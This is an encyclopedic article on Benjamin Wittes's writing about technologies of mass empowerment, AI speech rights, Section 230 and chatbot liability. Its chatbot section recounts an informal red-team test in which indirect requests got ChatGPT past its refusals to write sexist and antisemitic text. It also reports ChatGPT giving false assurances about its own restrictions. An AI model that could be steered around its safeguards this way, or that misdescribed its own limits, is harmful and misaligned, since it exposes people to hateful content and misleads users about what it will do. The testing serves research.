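# Benjamin Wittes on AI Liability and National Security

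## Benjamin Wittes, Lawfare and The Future of Violence

Benjamin Wittes is an American journalist and legal commentator. He edits *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security, and is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Most of his writing concerns presidential power, the courts and counterterrorism. He came to AI late, through his work since 2010 on how a government can keep people safe and free once tools that only states used to own are within anyone's reach. He has written no treatise on AI, and his views on chatbots, on who should pay when AI injures someone, and on the military use of AI are spread across a 2015 book, a law review article, and various essays, columns and recorded conversations.

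Wittes came to law through journalism. According to Brookings, he graduated from Oberlin College in 1990, covered the Justice Department and federal regulators for *Legal Times*, and wrote editorials on legal affairs for *The Washington Post* from 1997 to 2006. His early books cover the Starr investigation, judicial confirmations and the law of the war on terror.

Wittes started *Lawfare* with two law professors, Jack Goldsmith of Harvard and Robert Chesney of the University of Texas. He published the first post, *Welcome to Lawfare* (2010), on 1 September 2010, and confirms the date in *Lawfare Turns Ten* (2020). The three expected the site to be a personal blog on counterterrorism law for readers who already knew the subject. Fifteen years later, Wittes wrote in *The Situation* (2025) that he had never imagined it would move into technology policy or have a Monday editorial meeting of more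 than twenty people.

### Lawfare as a venue for AI law

In July 2025 *Lawfare* and the University of Texas School of Law launched *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025) introduced themselves as its hosts in *Lawfare Presents*. Kevin Frazier was a senior editor at *Lawfare* with a fellowship in AI and law at Texas; Alan Rozenshtein taught law at the University of Minnesota and was *Lawfare*'s research director. By November 2026 Frazier was hosting the recent episodes without Rozenshtein, on subjects that included Anthropic's corporate governance and what happens when AI lets police detect nearly every observable crime. Rozenshtein had gone to work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Lawfare*'s profile describes him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, on leave from Minnesota, and LawAI's *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein* lists him as a contributing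 editor at *Lawfare* as well. His job is relevant to readers of *Lawfare*'s coverage of Anthropic because he co-founded its AI podcast.

Two research projects bear more directly on who pays for harm. *Announcing a New Lawfare Project on 'Security by Design'* (Wittes and Rosenzweig, 2023) launched a multiyear study of the idea that software makers should build security in from the start. Wittes and Rosenzweig observed that people find Microsoft's monthly patches unremarkable but would not tolerate a car that needed monthly fixes. They wanted to know whether "security by design" has a usable definition and can be measured, who should turn it into standards, and how government should get firms to meet them. The options included liability and a safe harbour, which protects a firm from lawsuits if it meets a set standard. They took no position on whether liability was the right tool. Google provided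 the initial funding but had no editorial control over the results.

The other project is a tracker of bills in Congress that would change Section 230, the main US law on the liability of online services. According to *Lawfare*, the tracker began at the University of North Carolina's Center on Technology Policy under Matt Perault. *Lawfare* has hosted it since 2023. In a May 2025 update, *What Has Congress Been Doing on Section 230?*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2025) counted ten proposals to amend or repeal the law in the first months of the new Congress.

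Wittes edits the site that publishes the tracker and the *Scaling Laws* podcast, but other people run them, and a guest's opinion on the podcast is no evidence of what Wittes thinks. He hosted every episode of the original *Lawfare Podcast* in its early days. He publishes his own views under his own name, now mostly in the column *The Situation*, and Lawfare lists two instalments from March 2026 on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He also signed the 2023 announcement, but it consists of questions, so it is weaker evidence of his views than the column.

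Four terms come up throughout this work:

- Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. The injured person usually enforces it with a civil lawsuit.
- Section 230 is part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Courts generally may not treat an online service as the publisher of what others post on it, which gives the service, in the description of CITRIS's *Policy Lab launches Section 230 legislation database*, immunity from civil liability based on third-party content. There are exceptions, including one for sex trafficking that Congress added in 2018.
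- The First Amendment is the part of the US Constitution that bars government from abridging freedom of speech and of the press. It binds government and leaves private companies free to set their own rules.
- A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

### The argument of *The Future of Violence*

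Wittes wrote *The Future of Violence* (2015) with Gabriella Blum, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Israel Defense Forces and Israel's National Security Council. The core idea appeared earlier in *Innovation's Darker Future*, a Brookings paper of December 2010 in which Wittes imagined a student rebuilding the smallpox virus in a university laboratory. He introduced that paper to his readers in *Two New Brookings Papers by Lawfare Authors*, where he predicted that the executive branch would probably lose its monopoly on security policy as "technologies of mass empowerment" spread. These are widely available tools that let individuals do what once took a state. The book deals with three families of them: networked computers, biotechnology and robotics.

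Wittes and Blum's argument starts from the number of people who are able to attack. Gene labs, laptops and drones all have ordinary uses, and a society that wants those uses has to let a great many people own the equipment. Wittes and Blum reason that some of those people are certain to use it for evil. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a million people can each do something terrible, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing to do it in a given decade. The chance of at least one attack is then $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6}$, or about 63 per cent. With ten million capable people it rises above 99.99 per cent, even though each person is no more likely to attack. This is why Wittes and Blum speak of distributed threats, dangers that come from very many possible attackers and not from a few states or organised groups.

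Vulnerability spreads in the same way. People keep their data on machines they do not control, and attackers no longer have to be near their victims. Harvard Law School's account of the book gives the example that once driverless cars fill the roads, someone could cause crashes on a mass scale by tampering with the systems that control them. In that account, Blum sums up by saying that every person is now "naked, vulnerable, menacing, and essential".

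The means of defence spread too, so *The Future of Violence* does not predict a world of attackers and helpless victims. Credit card companies watch their customers' purchases for signs of fraud, private firms do much of the work of cybersecurity, and one company uses audio sensors to detect gunfire. In the post that announced the book, Wittes and Blum wrote of "many-to-many threats and defenses".

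In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum (2015) predict trouble for the theory of the state. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people give up part of their freedom to a sovereign, the Leviathan, in return for protection that makes their remaining freedom worth having. This bargain assumes that the government has something close to a monopoly of force. If a stranger abroad can attack a citizen at home, and the government can neither see the attack coming nor arrest anyone afterwards, the citizen has given up freedom without getting full protection in return. Wittes and Blum conclude that governments which cannot protect their people will lose legitimacy.

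The smallpox student illustrates the steps. In the version Wittes and Blum (2015) published in a *Wall Street Journal* essay adapted from the book, an anarchist graduate student in molecular biology orders gene-splicing equipment online and combines it with ordinary laboratory tools. He recreates a virus to which the general population has no immunity and uses published research to make it deadlier. He then infects himself, waits for the first symptoms and walks through an airport. At each stage, a safeguard that might have worked against an army or a terrorist cell has nothing to detect. The seller sees a normal order, and the student's colleagues see a normal experiment. In the 2010 version, which Wittes set in 2025, building and altering complex genomes has become so routine that nobody in the lab pays attention. The research is public and the airport is open. Even vaccination fails in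 the 2010 version, because the student has altered the virus to infect the people whom the government rushes to immunise.

Wittes and Blum cite a US advisory board on biosecurity, which in 2006 called the technology for synthesising DNA "readily accessible, straightforward". That supports the first stage of the story, but gives much less support to the later stages, where a single student makes the virus more lethal, gets it past a vaccine and keeps it transmissible. Most of the imagined deaths depend on those later stages. 2025 also passed without a known attack of this kind.

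The book's other main scenario is a murder by robot spider. A business rival on holiday in Provence steers the device into a shower, where it injects the victim with poison and then destroys itself. In a passage of Blum's essay "Invisible Threats" that Harvard Law School reprinted, the police never find a trace of the spider or the poison. The scenario illustrates the problems of attribution and borders, for which Wittes and Blum also give a real example. A hacker using the name OxOmar, who claimed to be Saudi, attacked thousands of Israelis online and pledged to destroy Israel. Different authorities and rules would apply depending on whether he was a war criminal, a terrorist or an ordinary computer criminal, but classifying him would not put a suspect in custody.

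### What Wittes and Blum would have governments do

Kathryn Urban, whose review for American University's *Book Review* covers the book's proposals in the most detail, stresses that Wittes and Blum still regard the state as the main provider of security. They think only states have both the ability to disrupt and deter attacks and a motive to cooperate across borders, but that states have to change how they provide security.

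More surveillance is first on the list, and Wittes and Blum defend it with an argument about liberty. They describe liberty and security as a "hostile symbiosis", in which the two strain against each other but neither survives alone. They reject the idea that security rises as liberty falls, pointing out that the least free countries are not the most secure. Airport screening, their everyday example, is intrusive but gives people the freedom to fly without fear. Their historical example is the Roman road network, which Rome built for soldiers and citizens but bandits found just as convenient. Rome put patrols on the roads, and travellers were freer as a result. Wittes and Blum argue that governments should likewise patrol the networks. In a review of *The Future of Violence* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Lieutenant Colonel Cameron Pringle of the US Air Force notes that for them this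 includes letting law enforcement gather metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. The National Security Agency had collected such records in bulk amid great controversy.

Blum accepts surveillance as protection against "lots of Little Brothers with far less accountability than democratic government has", provided it is subject to checks and balances and does not discriminate. She and Wittes also doubt that "privacy" is the right name for what people want to protect, because people readily trade personal data for services and welcome a bank that watches their spending for fraud.

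The airport and road examples show that a security measure can enlarge freedom, but not that any particular measure will. Bulk collection of phone records is a hard case because the people being watched usually cannot tell that it is happening or refuse it, whereas a bank customer can change banks. Whether such collection enlarges freedom therefore depends on how well the checks and balances work in practice.

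*The Future of Violence* would require firms that make or distribute components for computing, biotechnology and robotics to build in features that limit the damage from malicious or careless use, much as carmakers must fit airbags. It would also set legal liability standards for software, so that the maker and the user share the risk of a failure. The reasoning follows from the first half of the book. Even if attackers are too numerous to watch and too hard to find, the law can still reach the company whose product they used, and that company is often in the best position to make the product safer. Wittes returned to this idea in a 2017 article on Section 230, which applied it to online platforms, and in the 2023 software project.

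Wittes and Blum also recommend that states cooperate more through international policing and intelligence sharing, and Blum has raised the possibility of a multinational police force. She expects states to act alone across borders more often, including by targeted killing, and wants cooperation partly to prevent a "Wild West". Reviewers who liked the book found this its weakest part. Pringle thinks Wittes and Blum put too much faith in international law and norms. Urban complains that they never explain how policing could go beyond liaison bodies such as Interpol, and that they neglect agencies, such as the US military's Cyber Command and the Treasury's financial crimes unit, that already deal with scattered adversaries.

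### The missing attackers

Other reviewers rejected the premise. Reason's *Is That a Nuke in Your Pocket or Are You Just Happy*, a preview of a *Wall Street Journal* review, quoted the book's thought experiment of a world where billions of people carry nuclear weapons in their pockets, and called the whole thing fear-mongering. Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, made a more careful case in a *Cato Journal* review of *The Future of Violence* (2015). He grants that new technology will help some people do evil, since nearly every technology does, but argues that greater capacity for evil does not lead to evil acts at any fixed rate. He writes that most people are nice and have strong incentives to stay that way, that laws deter many of the rest, and that defences follow closely behind new dangers. His example of a drone attack comes from a Memorial Day parade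 in Marblehead, Massachusetts, where a man lost control of his drone and it hit two people. The pilot was very apologetic, and one of the people hit, who had a nick on the neck, declined treatment.

Of the terms in the sum above, Harper accepts only that the number of capable people is rising. He disputes how likely each of them is to attack, how likely an attack is to succeed, and whether those odds stay the same as defences improve. The record to 2015 supported him. He recalls that after the attacks of September 2001, Americans credited terrorists with the skills of nuclear engineers and bioweapons scientists, though the hijackers had carried box-cutters. He also cites the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, who argued that loud official worry about bioweapons had drawn terrorists' attention to these weapons. If Leitenberg is right, books like The Future of Violence could do similar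 harm.

Harper makes one large exception for engineered disease, which he concedes might do extraordinary damage before any defence could respond. He takes comfort from defences already in place, such as controlled access to essential tools and surveillance of people in the field. Wittes and Blum want similar measures, so on biology the two sides differ mostly about how much more to do. Harper's advice to study each technology separately therefore looks better than one theory for germs, drones and computers.

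Wittes and Blum can partly answer the objection that the attackers have not appeared. Their argument concerns rare, very large events, so a quiet decade is only weak evidence against it. This reasoning is sound, but it also means that quiet years can hardly confirm the thesis. Evidence about timing helps them more. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, insurgents and terrorists have historically lagged behind the leading edge of technology and adopted tools once civilians commonly used them. Islamic State flew drones only after they were widespread among hobbyists, and by 2018 insurgents in Afghanistan had them too. On this reading, Wittes and Blum predicted the right trend but expected it too early. Even so, Islamic State needed a special unit with detailed records to make its drones effective, so its example differs considerably from that of a lone student with a grudge.

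## Chatbot experiments and the question of machine speech

Wittes and Blum argued in 2015 that when a tool's users are too numerous to watch, the law should focus on the company that makes it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Wittes began testing how well the company controlled it. On 10 December he reported on his Substack that, to his surprise, the chatbot had repeatedly refused to write antisemitic poems. Eve Gaumond, a graduate student at Laval University in Quebec who had worked on language models, thought she could get it to comply. In *It Was Smart for an AI*, Gaumond and Wittes (2023) describe the three rounds of testing that followed.

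### What ChatGPT wrote and what it said it would not write

In the first round, Gaumond asked for a song that belittled women. ChatGPT refused or turned the request into a song about overcoming prejudice, and she needed seven attempts to get a mildly sexist version. By the next morning the same approach had stopped working, and she suspected that OpenAI had adjusted the system. She then looked for the opposite fault by asking for a story about a man who drove trains in Germany in February 1942. The chatbot listed troops, supplies and perhaps civilians on his train. It did not mention Jews, even after several questions about who else might have been there.

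In the second round, about a month later, Wittes interviewed ChatGPT for a podcast episode that Lawfare advertised as including a promise to stop producing racist and misogynistic content. The chatbot's answers ruled out any more songs of the kind Gaumond had obtained, any speech about Jews in the voice of a Nazi leader, and anything that trivialised the Holocaust. The answers were not a reliable forecast, and they were not a reliable record of the past either, because ChatGPT had no access to its earlier conversations. When Wittes asked about an offensive speech that another user had obtained, he named the wrong Nazi official, and ChatGPT did not correct him.

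Gaumond then tested all three assurances and found them false. The chatbot still refused direct requests for the speech, but indirect requests worked. She got a new sexist song on her second attempt. One story about a wartime massacre was so offensive that she and Wittes described it instead of printing it in full. Some of the worst output came with a notice that such text was inappropriate, and Gaumond and Wittes could not tell whether human moderators had played any part in that.

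Some of the false statements were harmless. In the interview, ChatGPT had also said it would not mention Nazi death camps, yet in the third round it discussed them when asked an ordinary historical question, as a student would want. (It also dated the mass deportations from Warsaw to Treblinka to October 1941. They began in July 1942, and the article does not correct the error.) A chatbot can overstate or understate its own restrictions, so its description of them is poor evidence of what it will do.

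ChatGPT's refusals had taken the form "I will not write this", so an informal test by two people could refute them with one counterexample. The test cannot show how often the safeguards failed. Gaumond and Wittes did not compare ChatGPT with other chatbots or hold the version fixed, and they saw its behaviour change overnight. They also treated hateful text as a stand-in for everything else OpenAI had prohibited, including encouragement of suicide and instructions for making bombs. That inference is weaker, since a company can enforce some limits more strictly than others. The results date from the winter of 2022–23 and do not show how chatbots behave in 2026.

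Wittes looked back on the tests in *Does artificial intelligence have free speech rights?*, a 2024 panel discussion by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech organisation. He said that OpenAI had built an impressive set of defences and that getting past them had taken several layers of trickery. He was less sure about open-source models, because users might remove such protections.

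Gaumond and Wittes concluded that OpenAI had not solved the safety problem of large language models, and doubted that it could make ChatGPT both more accurate and less offensive. Rules against hateful content had led the chatbot to describe a wartime railway without mentioning Jewish passengers, an omission they compared to Holocaust denial. A month later it did mention them, but it also trivialised a massacre. The two goals do conflict, but their own results suggest that improving one does not always worsen the other. The later version answered more accurately about the trains without writing anything hateful, and it refused the next request to trivialise the massacre. Some of the apparent conflict may have been a failure to distinguish hateful requests from legitimate ones.

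Where the goals conflict, Gaumond and Wittes wanted OpenAI to say what the product was for. A chatbot for academics should lean towards accuracy, since scholars expect to encounter disturbing material, while one for artistic work should lean towards the other goal. They thought OpenAI's stated aim, to build highly capable AI that benefits all of humanity, was too vague to settle the choice.

ChatGPT was less toxic than earlier models partly because a contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and murder. One worker told *Time* magazine of having recurring visions after reading one of these descriptions. Gaumond and Wittes also asked what use of a chatbot could justify that work, and doubted that writing quirky poetry or putting knowledge workers out of a job was important enough. They left their policy recommendations for another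 time.

### A machine with First Amendment rights

If a company cannot reliably control its chatbot, government might try to. Eight weeks after the experiments appeared, Wittes published *A Machine With First Amendment Rights* (2023), an essay on the constitutional obstacle to such government control. Its central sentence was "We have created the first machines with First Amendment rights", which he told readers to take very seriously but not literally. The argument has four premises.

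Wittes begins with the output of language models, which write text, make images and hold conversations. The First Amendment applies when people do these things. It makes no difference that a model draws on other people's work or has no beliefs, because the amendment protects expression and has never required originality. Google's autocomplete already produced expression of a sort, but only in fragments that disappear once the user picks another option.

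The second premise is that OpenAI is "indistinguishable from the New York Times Company for First Amendment purposes". Newspaper companies have long had First Amendment rights and have long used large machines to produce what they publish. The one difference Wittes sees is that people write what a newspaper prints, whereas OpenAI's machine generates its content autonomously, and he does not think this difference matters.

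The third premise is that OpenAI may restrict ChatGPT as it likes. It can train the model to avoid bigoted content or shut it down, and the model has no rights against its owner. The fourth is that the government can regulate the model's output only where the First Amendment already permits regulation of speech, as with defamation, incitement and copyright infringement. Wittes grants that, strictly, the right belongs to OpenAI and not to the machine. He thinks this is "a distinction without a difference" for a regulator, since the First Amendment bars the same laws either way.

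The argument depends mostly on its second premise, because the newspaper comparison works only if a company's right to publish what its people write extends to text that no person wrote. Few of Wittes's critics deny that the output looks like speech, and nobody disputes that OpenAI may retrain its own product.

At the 2024 panel, which FIRE recorded, Wittes called the essay "intentionally exploratory" and a provocation. He thought its conclusion was the logical extension of existing doctrine, but called it "repulsive". He expected all nine Supreme Court justices to answer no if asked whether machines have First Amendment rights. But he pointed out that "freedom of the press" originally meant Benjamin Franklin's freedom to operate a press, so the right includes the use of a machine. If a company builds a talking machine and chooses not to interfere with it, the government therefore has little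 room to interfere either. Without a change in doctrine, he said, "the regulator is the company that owns the machine", which in this case was OpenAI, whose safeguards Gaumond had got around.

When the host asked whether this was inevitable, Wittes said it was not. A court could write that current doctrine does not apply to AI, and start again. Another panellist, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought one justice had already hinted at a way out. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to carry, even when algorithms carry out those choices. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion what would follow if a company told an AI to remove hateful posts and let it decide what was hateful. In that case, she suggested, a human might not have made an expressive choice. An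 audience member objected that such a system still reflects the views of the people who trained it. Barrett did not settle the matter, but her doubt concerns the same difference that Wittes had set aside.

Wittes himself favoured more regulation. He told a room of First Amendment lawyers that he did not fear for the young technology, which belonged to some of the most powerful companies in the world, and that the real danger was that it would grow up in a "way too libertarian environment". He would start by regulating the use of AI to harass and terrorise individuals, especially teenagers, because laws against defamation and harassment already satisfy the First Amendment. He worried less about political fakes, and thought public mockery would deal with most of them. They are also harder to regulate. Jain noted that a court had recently blocked a California law against deepfakes that harm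 political candidates. The essay is therefore best read as a forecast of what courts will do if they extend their precedents, though Wittes hopes they will find a reason not to.

### Whose right is it?

Rozenshtein (2023), in *ChatGPT and the First Amendment*, replied within days. He agreed with Wittes that the First Amendment would limit any regulation of language models, but for a different reason. The law protects free expression to serve speakers' autonomy, listeners who benefit from an open exchange of ideas, and democratic government. Defenders of First Amendment rights for corporations say the law grants those rights because they serve the same purposes. Rozenshtein would therefore read "ChatGPT has First Amendment rights" as a claim that limiting the government's power over ChatGPT advances First Amendment values. The relevant interests are those of users who learn from the chatbot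 or write with its help.

Whether the right to free speech belongs to the company or the public can make a large difference, although for Wittes it makes no difference whether it belongs to the company or the machine. Suppose a state required chatbots to show a warning before giving medical advice. If the right is OpenAI's own, the rule infringes the company's freedom to speak, and it is not enough for the state to show that the rule does more good than harm. If the right exists for the sake of users, a court can ask whether the warning leaves them better or worse informed. Rozenshtein thought treating the right as the company's own could be disastrous, because so much of what technology companies do could pass for their speech.

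Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, rejects more of the argument. Salib (2024) considers each possible speaker in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He argues that the developers are not speaking, because they build a system that can express almost anything and can neither dictate nor predict its answers. The users are not speaking either, because they ask questions to get something other than their own thoughts. The AI has no constitutional rights, which under current law belong to humans within American jurisdiction.

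The remaining possible speaker is the company, and here Salib responds directly to the *New York Times* comparison. He reads the Supreme Court's cases to mean that a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people who make it up. If a group of pastors writes an appeal and forms a company to print it, the company can defend the appeal because the pastors could have done so. He writes that no justice has ever endorsed the view that a corporation has more speech rights than its human members. On this view, if no person at OpenAI is speaking through a given answer, OpenAI has no speech of its own to defend.

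Salib still gives AI output some protection, because Americans may want to hear it or use it to speak. On the interest in hearing, he relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist and the government refused to admit him. The Belgian had no First Amendment rights, so only his hosts' interest in listening was at stake, and the Court accepted a legitimate reason as enough to keep him out. By that standard, the government could forbid outputs that help someone make a chemical weapon. Salib fears that if such output were fully protected speech, the government might have to prove that it was aimed at causing imminent lawless action and likely to do so, which would be very hard to prove about a chatbot's output.

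Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, has argued that *Kleindienst* depended on the government's special power over immigration. The American Enterprise Institute's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* cites a precedent on the other side, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which also involved speech from abroad. The Court there protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda. Salib's case against corporate speech is stronger than his case for weak listeners' rights, and a court could accept the first without the second, which would put it close to Rozenshtein's position.

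The bigoted text that Gaumond obtained would be among the hardest output to ban, even under Salib's theory. A law against racist output singles out a viewpoint, and Salib concedes that its validity is uncertain if courts treat the output as the speech of an unprotected speaker. He suggests that cautious legislators ban all threats, which would include racist ones.

Other writers are closer to Wittes. A later Lawfare essay argues that the First Amendment probably protects AI output much as it protects human writing, with the usual exceptions such as defamation. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) treats the point as obvious and compares the alarm over chatbots to earlier panics about new media. It interprets the law as Wittes does but does not share his distaste for the result.

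### The Character.AI case and after

The first serious test in court was a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, lets people converse with invented characters, and Garcia blamed her son's conversations with a chatbot modelled on *Game of Thrones*. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the company argued that the First Amendment barred all such private injury claims. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) adds that the defendants compared the app's characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games.

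Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. According to an account carried by the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output. The ruling was a setback for the view that the company itself is the speaker, but it left room for the approach Rozenshtein had proposed two years earlier.

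The ruling was also tentative. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, describes the court as visibly uncomfortable with the question and finds it odd that a company could invoke listeners' rights without being a listener. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the First Amendment analysis "cursory" and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. A trial judge's decision also does not bind other courts.

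No higher court reviewed it. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. As JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains, the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit. In mid-2026, the Columbia Journalism Review was still telling journalists that there was no concrete precedent on whether the law protects AI-generated text.

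Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block California's limits on algorithmic feeds for children, and told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms which predict what a user will find interesting are not protected speech. The ruling does not apply directly to chatbots, because they compose text rather than choose among posts that people have written. It does show a court refusing to treat everything a company's software produces as the company's own expression.

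The more direct test is a suit against OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied in October that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court could rule on that argument, or decide the case on the duty to warn and leave the status of machine speech open.

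## Liability: from online platforms to AI developers

A duty to warn may decide the Florida lawsuit against OpenAI, and Wittes wanted courts to enforce that kind of duty against online services well before ChatGPT existed. He made the case with Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, in *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017). The article argues that judges had made Section 230 a much wider immunity than Congress intended, and that narrowing it would harm neither free speech nor innovation. It discusses websites rather than AI, but it is the most detailed account Wittes has written or co-written of when a technology company should be held responsible for what people do with its product.

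### How the immunity grew

The opening example is Omegle, a website that paired strangers at random for private chats. Its front page warned that sexual predators had used the service and told visitors to use it at their own peril. Citron and Wittes point out that a business renting private rooms to strangers would have to do far more than post a warning if it knew predators used the rooms to meet children. Omegle probably did not have to do more under the prevailing reading of Section 230.

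Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service that used software to filter profanity. When a user defamed a securities firm on one of its bulletin boards, the court treated Prodigy as the publisher, partly because it had tried to screen what people posted. A service that screened nothing would have been safer. Section 230 removed that penalty for screening with two provisions. The first bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of information "provided by another", which protects it when its screening misses something. The second protects it when it removes material in good faith.

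Courts then applied the first provision to services that had no interest in screening. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the immunity of Backpage, a classified advertising site, against claims by victims of sex trafficking, despite evidence that it had removed posts discouraging trafficking and stripped identifying data from photographs. Another court protected eBay from a claim that had little to do with speech, brought by a buyer who got mercury poisoning from vacuum tubes sold on the site.

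Citron and Wittes admit that the first provision is broadly worded and does not require a service to screen anything. They rely on the section's heading, which refers to "Good Samaritan" blocking, and on what members of Congress said in 1995. Both are good evidence of what Congress wanted, but a heading carries less weight than the text below it. Their case for amending the statute is therefore stronger than their case that the courts misread it.

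### The reasonable steps standard

They propose two remedies. They would prefer courts to read the law more narrowly, applying the immunity only to claims that treat a service as the publisher of users' content, and only to services that make good-faith efforts against illegal activity. A 2016 appeals decision had already adopted the first limit. Two men had used a modelling website to lure a woman to a false audition, where they drugged and raped her. She sued the site's owner for failing to warn her about men it allegedly knew to be dangerous, and the court held that Section 230 did not protect the owner from that claim.

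Citron and Wittes thought most judges were unlikely to change course, so they also drafted an amendment. It would limit the first provision to a service that "takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services". A court would first ask whether the claim arose from content that someone else had provided. If so, the service would be immune if it showed that its response to unlawful use was reasonable for a service of its kind and size. A service that could not show this would lose its immunity, but the plaintiff would still have to prove the case under ordinary law.

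Their examples show how the standard would work. In 2016 Wittes had surveyed foreign groups that the US government lists as terrorist organisations and found several, including Hamas and Hezbollah, openly using Facebook or Twitter. He and Citron still expected Twitter to keep its immunity, because it had hundreds of millions of users and had removed close to 377,000 accounts in six months for promoting terrorism. They suspected that Omegle could not show a similar effort.

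The two remedies differ more than the article suggests. Under the narrower reading, a service that makes a good-faith effort keeps its immunity even if that effort is negligent or reckless, whereas under the amendment a negligent service could lose it. The amendment is also unclear about what has to be reasonable. Its text refers to unlawful uses of the service in general, but Citron and Wittes later describe the test as whether the service took reasonable steps against the particular illegality in the lawsuit. A large platform with a good overall record that ignored one victim's complaints might pass the first version and fail the second.

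### Would services remove too much?

The most serious objection is the cost of litigation. A judge can often dismiss a Section 230 case at the outset, because the only question is who provided the content. Whether a company acted reasonably depends on facts, and establishing them takes documents, witnesses and experts. A service that cannot predict the result, or cannot afford to litigate, has reason to delete anything that draws a complaint. Citron and Wittes accept part of this objection. They write that without immunity, internet providers would probably remove valuable material whenever hecklers demanded it, and a footnote warns that European pressure might make the largest platforms remove too much extremist speech.

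They answer that a platform without immunity can still win its case. *The Washington Post* has no blanket immunity from suits over its articles and still publishes. Employers once predicted that liability for sexual harassment would ruin workplaces, and it did not. The present rule also discourages speech, because people who suffer online abuse often close their accounts or stop writing. They add that carmakers had almost complete protection from suits over crash injuries through the 1960s, and that cars became much safer as that protection weakened.

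The point about victims' speech is sound, because a count of deleted posts leaves out the posts that frightened people never write. The newspaper comparison is less convincing. An editor reads an article before printing it, while a platform may receive millions of posts a day and earn almost nothing from any one of them, so it loses little by deleting a doubtful one. The closest real test supports the critics. When Congress added the sex-trafficking exception in 2018, Craigslist responded by closing its entire American personals section, most of which had nothing to do with trafficking. But the 2018 law also created a new crime, and a civil standard that rewards reasonable effort might have caused less alarm.

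Omegle's history supports both sides. In 2021 a young woman sued the company for pairing her, when she was 11, with a man in his thirties who then abused her online for years. A federal judge in Oregon let the case proceed in 2022. He reasoned that she was challenging the design of a product that matched children with adults, and that Omegle could have changed the design without reviewing anyone's messages. The parties settled, and Omegle closed in November 2023. The case achieved what Citron and Wittes wanted, without an amendment. It also ended a service that many adults had used lawfully, and its founder, Leif K-Brooks, wrote that he could no longer bear the stress and expense of running it and fighting its misuse.

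Congress has not adopted the reasonable steps wording, and the general immunity remains in force in late 2026. Courts are narrowing it as the Oregon judge did. Mobile Dev Memo's *Considering the future of Section 230*, a podcast episode with Ben Sperry of the International Center for Law and Economics, discusses rulings in California and New Mexico that focus on the design of social media products instead of the content they host. If that approach spreads, plaintiffs may be able to avoid much of Section 230 without any change to its text.

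### Wittes on AI developers

Wittes discussed AI liability on the 2024 panel that FIRE recorded, where the host asked whether Section 230 protects AI companies. Samir Jain answered that it depends on who created the content. If a model invents a fact, he said, its developer has at least partly created the falsehood and should have no immunity. If the model reproduces an image from its training data unchanged, the developer has a better argument for immunity. Andy Phillips, who represents plaintiffs in defamation cases, largely agreed.

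Wittes would also deny immunity in much of the second case. Someone who leaves a comment on a website has submitted it to the site. In his view, a company that collects everything he has ever written without asking, and then reproduces it, has received nothing from a user and is itself "the user who submitted the content".

This fits the ordinary meaning of "provided", but it may also deny protection to search engines, which copy pages that nobody submitted to them. In 2017 Citron and Wittes counted search engines among the services that deserved protection. To separate them from chatbots, Wittes would need another distinction, perhaps that a search result leads the reader to the original page while a chatbot usually presents the text as its own answer. He did not offer one on the panel.

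Other specialists share his conclusion, though not always his reason. In Lawfare's *Cox and Wyden on Section 230 and Generative AI*, the law's two drafters doubt that it protects generative AI output. Matt Perault had argued in *Lawfare* that it does not, and he debated the question with Jess Miers of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, in Lawfare's *Does Section 230 Protect ChatGPT?* Lawyers on the podcast Law Disrupted still call the question unresolved when the output comes from an exchange with a user.

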